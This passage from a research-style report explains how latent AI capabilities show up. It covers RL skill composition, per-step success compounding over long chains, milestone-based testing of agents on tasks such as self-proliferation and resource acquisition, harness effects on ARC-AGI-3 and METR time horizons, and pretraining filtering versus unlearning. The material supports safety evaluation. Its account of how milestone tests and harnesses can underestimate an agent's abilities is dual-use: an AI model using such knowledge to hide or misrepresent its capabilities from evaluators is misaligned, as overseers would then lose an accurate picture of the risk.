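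Two other studies tested whether training on short combinations carries over to longer or differently arranged ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had trained on and with new arrangements of the operations. It learned balanced expressions such as (9 − 2) × (5 + 3) before deeply nested ones, and it remained weak at expressions nested on the right, such as 50 − (6 × (9 − 2)). Both examples need three operations, so sorting problems only by length would have hidden the difference.

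*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that a model had to solve the first to get the full statement of the second. On tests that chained three problems together, RL on these pairs rather than on the original problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 40% to 69%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 70% to 80%. These gains are consistent with learning to combine skills, but greater reliability on each problem could produce similar gains. If the three problems are equally hard and success on each is independent, a score of 40% corresponds to about 74% on each problem, and 69% to about 89%, so a 15-point improvement per problem would explain the smaller model's 29-point gain on the chain.

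### Training on parts and training on wholes

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training by training one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on single-step problems and another only on multi-step problems, for the same number of RL steps. The problems used data structures (ways of organising information in a computer) because a program can check the answers exactly. A single-step problem might give the list [1, 2, 3] and ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step problem might then ask the model to delete the item at position 0, insert 5 at position 1, and give only the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training used problems of length 5 to 10, and tests went up to 30.

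Training on single steps often improved single-step scores but did little for multi-step problems, while training on multi-step problems improved multi-step scores and kept or improved single-step scores. The same difference appeared with two models from other families. It was modest when the chain repeated one operation, larger when insertions and deletions alternated, and largest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to merge. On the branching problems, all models were close to perfect on the separate steps, but the one trained on single steps fell to nearly zero on longer problems. Even the model trained on multi-step problems got much worse as they grew longer. A small trial on a benchmark of software tools, where a single step is one function call and a multi-step problem needs several, showed the same pattern.

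He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the model's failures:

Pr(failure on the whole task) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps in training, and C measures how much more often some kind of step comes up in the whole task than in single-step training. For a chain of T steps, C is at least T as long as the model has some chance of completing every step. If the single steps match the chain perfectly, C equals T, so a 1% error rate over ten steps means at most a 10% chance of failure. If they match badly, the bound can be useless. For example, if one kind of input, such as a list just after a deletion, makes up 1% of the single-step problems but comes up in every ten-step task, a model that always fails on that input scores 99% on single steps and 0% on the whole task. This example shows why the bound cannot be improved in general, which He and colleagues prove.

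Success on a whole task is good evidence that a model can do the parts. If a mistake in the first step always spoils the result, a model that completes 90% of the whole tasks must get the first step right at least 90% of the time. Success on the parts is only weak evidence that a model can complete the whole task. Testers of separate skills need to ask how the developer will train the model next. More RL on the same separate skills gives little reason to expect a jump in combined tasks, but RL on whole tasks may well cause one.

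### Why steady progress can look sudden

If a model does know how to combine the steps, it completes a chain of n independent steps with probability pⁿ, where p is its success rate per step, as in the five-step problem discussed earlier. The table shows this probability for chains of 10 and 50 steps.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 85% | 20% | 0.03% |
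| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

On the 50-step task, the success rate stays below 1% until the model is right 90% of the time on each step, and then rises abruptly. For small error rates, halving the error per step doubles the length of the chain the model can finish. A model that is right 99% of the time per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5% it has an even chance of completing 138.

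The result changes if the model can retry steps or if steps differ in reliability. If the model can notice a failed step and retry it once, a step that works 80% of the time works 96% of the time, and a chain of ten such steps succeeds 66% of the time instead of 11%. For the same average success rate per step, uneven steps make the chain less likely to succeed. Nine steps at 100% and one at 0% average 90%, but the model never finishes.

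When successes tend to occur in the same runs, a model completes more long chains than its average accuracy per step would suggest. Suppose that a model gets every step right on half of its runs, perhaps because it has understood the problem, and 60% of the steps right on the other half. Its average is 80% per step. A tester who knew only that average would predict that the model completes 11% of ten-step chains, but it completes about 50%. The predictions in the table are therefore most reliable when the tester has measured every step separately and has some reason to think that failures are independent.

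### Testing a long task by its milestones

A tester can use the same multiplication to estimate success rates that are too small to observe. Suppose a task has four stages, and an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) passes each one 10% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, so a tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Testing each stage separately would take about 30 attempts per stage for similar confidence, or 120 in total.

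Phuong and colleagues introduced this milestone method in 2024 to test agents on tasks such as setting up their own infrastructure or acquiring resources. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the tester first divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, the tester prepares a starting state in which the earlier ones are complete and runs the agent from there several times. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole task. Statisticians have used the same idea since the 1950s to estimate the probability of rare events.

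On one of these tasks, two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at each of the four milestones. Phuong and colleagues estimated that the chance of completing the task in one trial was at most less than 1 in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have ruled out only success rates above 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The milestones allow much smaller limits because an agent has to pass all four, so the upper limits on the separate rates are multiplied together.

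Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that such estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note. Small samples are one possible cause. In the example with four stages at 10%, ten attempts at a stage produce no success 35% of the time. At least one of the four stages will therefore show no successes in 82% of tests, which makes the product of the observed rates zero. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, because occasional high values make up for the zeros, but a single test will usually give a figure that is too low. Upper limits like the one above avoid this sampling problem by allowing for successes that did not show up.

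An agent may also skip a milestone by taking a route the tester didn't foresee. Or its successes at different milestones may occur together, as in the example of the model that sometimes understands the whole problem. More attempts at each milestone don't fix either issue.

### What a failed attempt erases

A milestone test estimates the chance of success in a single pass, but people can let a real agent retry many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the result then depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

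Suppose that a task has k milestones, that the agent passes each with probability p, and that it makes B attempts altogether, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can start in B − k + 1 places, so for small p the chance of completing the task is about

(B − k + 1) × pᵏ.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. The number of ways to choose k of them is the binomial coefficient C(B, k), so the chance is about

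C(B, k) × pᵏ.

With four milestones at 1% each and 20 attempts, an agent that loses its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row. That run can start in 17 places, so the chance of success is about 1.7 in ten million. An agent that keeps its progress can succeed on any four attempts, and there are 4,845 ways to choose them. Allowing for the small overlap between these cases, its chance is about 4.3 in 100,000, roughly 250 times as high.

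The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. The table gives the expected number of successful agents among a million, each making the stated number of attempts. In the middle column, the agent saves its progress once, after the second milestone.

| Attempts | Every failure erases all progress | One save, after the second milestone | All progress saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 43 |
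| 40 | 0.37 | 6.9 | 690 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 190 | 142,000 |

Doubling the attempts from 20 to 40 roughly doubles the chance of completing the task if failures erase all progress, but multiplies it by 16 if all progress is kept. With 200 attempts, the chance is 2 in a million in the first case and 14% in the second, even though the success rates at the four milestones are the same. With that budget, the ability to complete the task is practically absent if failures erase progress and latent if they don't. A harness that saves progress could therefore cause a jump in success without any change to the model.

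### How much a record of failures can rule out

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes at any milestone a clean sheet. They ask how many attempts by a real agent such a record can cover while keeping the chance of success at or below a chosen limit. As an example, they reanalyse the Gemini models' four-milestone record, which has ten failures at each milestone, using a 1% limit and 97.5% confidence.

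As for repeated sampling, the first step is to use the run of failures to set an upper limit on p, the probability of passing a milestone. If p is the same for every milestone, 40 failures rule out values above 8.8%. At that limit, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs such a run to finish, and B attempts contain B − 3 places where one could start. Adding up the probabilities for each starting place gives a total below 1% for up to 166 places, or 169 attempts.

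A more exact computer calculation extends this to 185, because the formula counts some starting points that an agent cannot use after a failure. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

Testers who know whether a failure erases all progress can work out how much testing they need. With four milestones and a small fixed limit on risk, if failures erase everything, the number of failures required grows with the fourth root of B, the number of attempts to cover, so covering ten times as many attempts takes about 1.8 times as much testing. If all progress stays, it takes about ten times as much. For a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 and a million attempts to cover, testers need about 1,200 failures if failures erase everything and about 16 million if all progress stays, which is too many to run for a long agent task.

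The position of the saves also determines where testing is most useful. At a success rate of 1% per milestone, an agent needs about 100 attempts to pass one milestone if it can save right afterwards, and about 10,000 to pass two in a row without saving between them. Over several thousand attempts, it will almost certainly pass the single milestone, so seeing it fail there in a small test provides little reassurance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, in the limit of rare success, the most efficient test divides its attempts equally among the milestones in the stretches between saves that remain hard, and uses almost none on the others. The proof assumes that every stretch is clearly hard or clearly easy for the given number of attempts, with one borderline stretch treated separately.

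The method gives a guarantee only if every test attempt fails, but the formulas for the probability of completing the task hold for any known success rates.

### Prepared states and real ones

All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that at every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was from the tester's prepared state. Milestone tests do not check whether this assumption holds.

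The assumption can fail because an agent may reach a milestone with something the prepared state lacks, such as notes from its earlier work or a file it wrote in a form it can easily use. A prepared state can also be tidier than anything the agent would produce itself, and then the test overestimates the agent's chances. Finding out which of these happens requires a comparison with states the agent has reached unaided, but in the cases that matter most the agent may never reach the later milestones unaided.

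The assumption can also fail because of a hidden common cause. Suppose there are two milestones, and 10% of runs use a setting in which every attempt succeeds, while every attempt in the other runs fails. A tester who starts a fresh run for each attempt will measure a 10% success rate at each milestone and predict a 1% rate for passing both. The true rate is 10%, because a run that passes the first milestone always passes the second. More testing makes the two measurements more precise but does not correct the prediction. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, because its chance of passing a milestone then rises with each failure.

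The model behind the calculations assumes that the agent must pass every milestone in the stated order, with no other route, and it leaves out the resources needed to prepare the states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore present the reanalysis of the Gemini record as conditional. Their figures of 169 and 10 attempts hold if the ten runs at each milestone were independent and if the agents would have done no better from states they had reached themselves.

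## Tools, harnesses and information from outside the model

Saving an agent's progress is one way a harness can turn failure into success. Some parts of a harness supply something the weights lack, while others only help the model succeed more often at what it could already do. An evaluator with enough samples can find a rare success before anyone improves the harness, but sampling will not reveal a fact the model never learned.

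### What each part of a harness adds

| Part of the harness | What it supplies | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Facts missing from the weights | Ask for the right thing and use the result |
| Calculator or code execution | Exact calculation | Set up the right calculation |
| Memory | Earlier observations and reasoning that have dropped out of the prompt | Work out something worth keeping |
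| Retries | More chances | Succeed some of the time |
| Checks by running code | Verdicts and error messages | Write something close enough to repair |

Search is the clearest case of adding something the model lacks, while retries are the clearest case of only raising its success rate. A calculator can do either, depending on how accurate the model already is. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by long multiplication takes 400 single-digit products. A model that gets each product right 99% of the time gets all 400 right in about 2% of attempts, ignoring mistakes in the addition. The ability is latent, and a calculator makes it reliable. At 95% per product, the chance is about one in a billion, so the ability is absent for any realistic number of samples, and the calculator adds it.

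A harness can also contain much of the ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger language models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what people in a described situation know, believe or want. Each stronger model was given 195 questions with their answers and could revise its harness any number of times. The best harness raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

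Most of the gain came from moving reasoning into fixed program code, sending each type of question to its own procedure, and enforcing the answer format. Longer reasoning and extra samples contributed less. Enforcing a format brings out an ability the model has, but fixed code does the reasoning for the model. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions for which rules are hard to write, such as what one person thinks another believes. As with the weight edits in WeightCode, a stronger model's knowledge entered the system without passing through training examples. An evaluator can test how much the harness contributes by putting a much weaker model into it. If that model does nearly as well, most of the ability is in the harness.

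### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline.

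According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long, which is called compaction. Neither feature contains any information about the games.

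| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different levels of reasoning effort. When effort is matched, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. More reasoning did not make up for lost memory. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run also cost less at maximum effort, $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard run.

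OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers examined how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played the games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same effect.

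Forgetting can make a model much less likely to get through a long game without a mistake. In a hypothetical game that takes 200 actions to win, a model might work out the rules correctly 99% of the time. If it has to work them out again before every action, it gets through the game without misunderstanding them in about 13% of attempts. If it works them out once and remembers them, it does so in 99%.

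Astra's ability was therefore latent under the Standard harness, where it lacked access to its own earlier thoughts. ARC Prize reports both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, which it believes should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety evaluator needs the Provider Adapter result, since users of OpenAI's own products get those features.

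Comparisons between models also go wrong if they mix harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over Sol.

The July experiment was a warning that the Standard harness understated what OpenAI's models could do, but it was less useful for predicting by how much. With memory, Sol went from 87 points short of a perfect score to 62 points short, and Astra, at maximum effort, went from 37 points short to 1. The two results come from different sets of games, but they suggest that how much a harness helps depends on the model.

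ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could execute its own code. For one maze-like game it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. But Astra wrote the tools itself, so the knowledge in them came from its weights and from what it saw in the games, whereas in Qian and colleagues' experiment that knowledge came from a different model.

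### When a better harness changes little

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that changing the harness had almost no effect on measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR, a research organisation, usually uses two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct runs a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before the model carries one out. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models.

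METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in Triframe. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it repeatedly resampled its results at random. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is about even, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token allowance for Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result. METR had adapted the two products itself and thought that small improvements might help them moderately. Both products are mainly for work alongside a person, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a user who wasn't there.

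*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for programming tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of these differences could have been due to chance. But token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A tester who sets a tight token limit could therefore record a failure with one harness and a success with another, although both would succeed with a generous limit.

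These findings are compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The harnesses in METR's comparison all let an agent act, see what happened and continue, whereas the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to keep. Restoring something a model depends on can produce a jump in scores, but switching between adequate harnesses probably won't.

### Breaking a long task into familiar pieces

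Most agent harnesses put the whole history of a task into one growing prompt. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a different design, the Recursive Language Model (RLM). It stores long texts outside the prompt, and the main model writes programs that split them up and send the pieces to other copies of the model. Each copy receives a short problem of a familiar kind, even if the model was never trained on anything as long as the whole task.

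One study used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In one task, training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and test texts up to 4 million. When trained without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive language model (RLM) harness, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Some of the skill also carried over to different subjects. For example, training the model to sort questions by topic helped it check longer sets of messages for spam.

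For a harder test, they used eight sets of long problems and compared two starting models. The figures are average scores out of 100.

| Setup | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Pi, a conventional agent harness | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| RLM harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM harness, RL on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
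| RLM harness, RL on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM harness, fine-tuning on worked solutions | Not tested | 58.5 |

Without extra training, the same harness raised the newer model's average by more than 15 points and lowered the older model's by 7. An evaluator who had tried it only on the older model would have had little reason to expect the gain. Training on short tasks helped less here than in the first experiment, because the short tasks no longer shared an obvious method with the long ones. The synthetic tasks and worked solutions did better, but part of that gain came from outside the model being trained, because a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had found suitable methods for each type of problem and built practice tasks around them.

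The last experiment tested whether the trained model could do several such tasks in a row. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 problems that it solved 97.5% of the time on average, and gave it random series of four, in which it had to solve each problem to get the next. If the problems were independent, it should have finished about 90% of the series, or more because it had two attempts at each problem. It finished 55.2%. The 97.5% is probably a little too high because they chose problems the model did well on, but that can't explain the gap. Telling the model to hand the remaining problems to a fresh copy of itself lowered the rate to 47.2%, while training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%. Someone who had tried only the instruction would have concluded that this feature of the harness was useless.

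### Expressing a gain as training compute

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a new tool or prompt raises the score of a model with training compute C to p*, and the same kind of model would need training compute C′ to reach p* without the addition, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the addition improves the score on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would.

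Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. In a survey of several kinds of additions to models, Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train, so the tools improved performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

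| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Above 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step prompting | Above 9 | None | 10 times |
| A second model choosing the best of 100 answers | Above 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent harness for programming | Above 10 | None | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the estimates are lower limits, because the researchers know only that a smaller model with the addition beat a larger one without it. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as generally capable as extra training would.

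The measure doesn't distinguish latent abilities from absent ones either. It puts step-by-step prompting, which adds no outside knowledge, on the same scale as a search engine, which adds facts. For facts newer than a model's training data, the gain has no sensible value, because longer training on the old data would never supply them.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later estimated the gain from training models to reason at length before answering. It fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first such model. On GPQA, a set of science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute. Across three benchmarks and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and centred on about 10. Results from Anthropic's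 models suggest that the training and the longer thinking contributed roughly equally, which would be a factor of about 3 each, since the gains multiply. Epoch AI stresses that the data are sparse and that it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

### Knowledge that pretraining left out

A loss of capability can be measured in the same unit, training computation. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With individual medical tokens hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead gave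 a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in other sciences hardly changed.

Filtering makes it possible to compare missing knowledge with knowledge that is only hidden. Rathi and Radford also took a normally pretrained model and used unlearning, a further stage of training meant to scramble its medical knowledge. They then fine-tuned the filtered and unlearned models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an ordinary model. The unlearned model's loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. At the largest size, the filtered model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned one. Donoway and colleagues expect a steep early drop when training elicits a skill and a gradual one when it teaches a skill.

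A model may still need little data to learn knowledge it is missing. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress knowledge during pretraining, found that its largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel. Training the model against medical text during pretraining, in addition to filtering, raised the amount needed to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the pretraining data. However, loss is a lenient measure, because a model can lower it by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical articles, much as it can learn an answer format without learning arithmetic.

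In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text on a hazardous area of biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tested the models' knowledge with exam-style questions. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on relevant text as models with other safeguards. The difference from *DETER* could come from the stricter test, the models' size or the filters themselves, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

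The knowledge was much easier to supply in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and asked the models each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage, so they lacked the facts but could use them when given them. The ability to answer was absent relative to a budget of prompts and samples, but latent relative to one that included a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues add that if the information is that easy to find, people could look it up themselves, and the model may give them little extra help.

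### Imitating a missing tool

A test with today's tools can put an upper limit only on what the model can do with those tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% was a correct measurement of the model in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, but the same model reached 38.3% with better memory. Even thousands of failures with the same tools can't rule out success with better ones, because every attempt is missing the same component.

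A tester can study the effect of a tool before it exists by having a person or a program supply the output it would give, as the passages did in the open-book test of O'Brien and colleagues. If the model then completes the task, it can already do the rest of the work, and a working tool could cause a sudden improvement. If it still fails, it lacks something else too, and the tool alone is unlikely to be enough.

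Giving a model perfect tool output tests only whether it can use that output. With a real tool, it must also decide when to use the tool and what to ask for. Suppose a model completes a task 80% of the time when it receives the right document. When it must write its own request, and a person fetches whatever it asks for, it asks for the right document 30% of the time. If a real search tool finds that document for 60% of good requests, the model should succeed about 14% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6). This estimate assumes, as a milestone test does, that the model does no better with real output than with imitated output. It also covers only one search, and a model that can search again after a poor result may do considerably better.

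Training experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some evidence on whether behaviour with an imitated tool carries over to the real one. During training on three of their eight sets of problems, they replaced the answers from other copies of the model with prepared correct answers. When the model was tested with real copies, its average score rose from 53.1 to 71.2 on one set. It hardly changed on the other two, from 64.8 to 64.9 and from 13.5 to 15.2, though the model needed far fewer turns and tokens on the first of these.

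A person can imitate a tool only if somebody can describe it. The person may also provide more help than the tool would, for example by picking out the one relevant paragraph from a long document. To allow for unforeseen improvements, Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. The size of the buffer would depend on how much future improvements might add, and Epoch AI's estimates for reasoning training alone range from no gain to a factor of 100.

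## Abrupt learning during further pretraining

The last of the six routes is more pretraining. A developer continues an existing training run or trains a larger model on more text, and the model may gain an ability that earlier versions lacked. Researchers call the amount of pretraining a model's scale and usually measure it in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. An evaluator can't run the next large pretraining in advance, so any forecast has to come from smaller models or from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

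A language model's average loss on new text falls smoothly and predictably as scale increases. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether particular abilities improve just as steadily or whether some appear suddenly at unpredictable scales.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay close to random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Their score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOPs.

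Performance that stays flat as models grow can mislead even their developers. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which kept GPT-3's basic design, later beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

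Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and every model in a family gives one wrong option a probability of 35%. As the models grow, the probability of the right option rises steadily, from 20% to 25%, 30% and 40%. A grader who looks only at the most probable option records three failures and then a success, although nothing sudden happened inside the models. The score for a whole benchmark jumps in the same way if many of its questions cross this threshold at about the same scale.

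Exact-match scoring has a similar effect on long answers. If a model has N parameters and its loss per token follows a power law, (N/c)^α with α below zero, then the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about

exp(−(N/c)^α)^L,

provided that errors on different tokens are independent. This is the same multiplication that makes long chains of steps fail. The table applies it to invented models whose loss per digit halves, starting from 3 bits, with each tenfold increase in size.

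| Parameters | Chance of getting one digit right | Average wrong digits out of five | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12.5% | 4.4 | 0.003% |
| 100 million | 35% | 3.2 | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 59% | 2.0 | 7% |
| 10 billion | 77% | 1.1 | 27% |
| 100 billion | 88% | 0.6 | 52% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then climbs. On a 100-question test, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the second model would score zero 57% of the time.

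Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic questions by counting wrong digits instead of grading whole answers, and found that accuracy on the same answers improved smoothly with scale. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and the multiple-choice grade. That share depends partly on how many tasks use those two scores. The rescored GPT-3 answers are better evidence that the choice of score can make smooth improvement look abrupt, because only the scoring changed.

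Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still close to random. But they pointed out that this improvement neither explains why the score jumps nor predicts the scale at which it will. In the multiple-choice example, someone who tracked only the rise in the right option's probability from 20% to 30% could not predict when the model would start choosing it, because that also depends on the probability of the rival option.

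### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Some jumps remain even with a graded score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. It measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Like accuracy, both measures began to improve markedly only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain value.

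MMLU is an awkward test case because a model has to learn to answer with a letter before its score can reflect its knowledge. The probability of the correct letter also stays low until then, so even a graded score doesn't separate a jump in knowledge from a jump in following the format. An evaluator could tell them apart by asking the same questions in a form that doesn't use answer letters.

Evidence from outside benchmarks avoids this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a study that tracked the loss on one million individual tokens through five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at points that recurred across runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly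 at the same time, including the length of the words a model produces and the development of its vocabulary. None of these measures uses a pass mark, so the scoring can't have created the sudden changes. However, the changes occur in small models or in single predictions, and few of them amount to an ability that a safety evaluator would test.

### An ability can form before prompts reach it

One explanation for a late jump is that the model already has the ability, but ordinary instructions do not yet elicit it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed this in small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. To draw one, a model has to be able to change size and colour independently.

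Early in training, the models drew something close to one of the circles they knew. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs began drawing small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The researchers then tried two stronger methods on the saved checkpoints. One was a form of steering, which adds or subtracts the part of the instruction vector that represents a concept such as blue. The other exaggerated the instruction, for example by describing the colour as (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), where the last number is the amount of blue. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, and neither worked much before that.

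If the budget includes steering, the ability was absent until about step 6,000 and latent afterwards. With only ordinary prompts, it stayed absent for at least another 2,000 steps. In another experiment, Park and colleagues put the instruction-reading component of a fully trained model into earlier checkpoints, and ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point as steering. The later training therefore seems to have mostly taught the model to connect instructions to something it could already do.

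In a test on photographs of celebrities, the models had to generate women wearing hats, a combination missing from their training data. With steering, accuracy rose at about 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million. An evaluator who steered each checkpoint would have had a long warning, but would have needed to know in advance which concepts to combine. Park and colleagues could also score the pictures automatically, using classifiers they had trained for colour, size and the other properties. They acknowledge that their concepts are simple and that most of the evidence comes from artificial data.

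### Success that depends on the random seed

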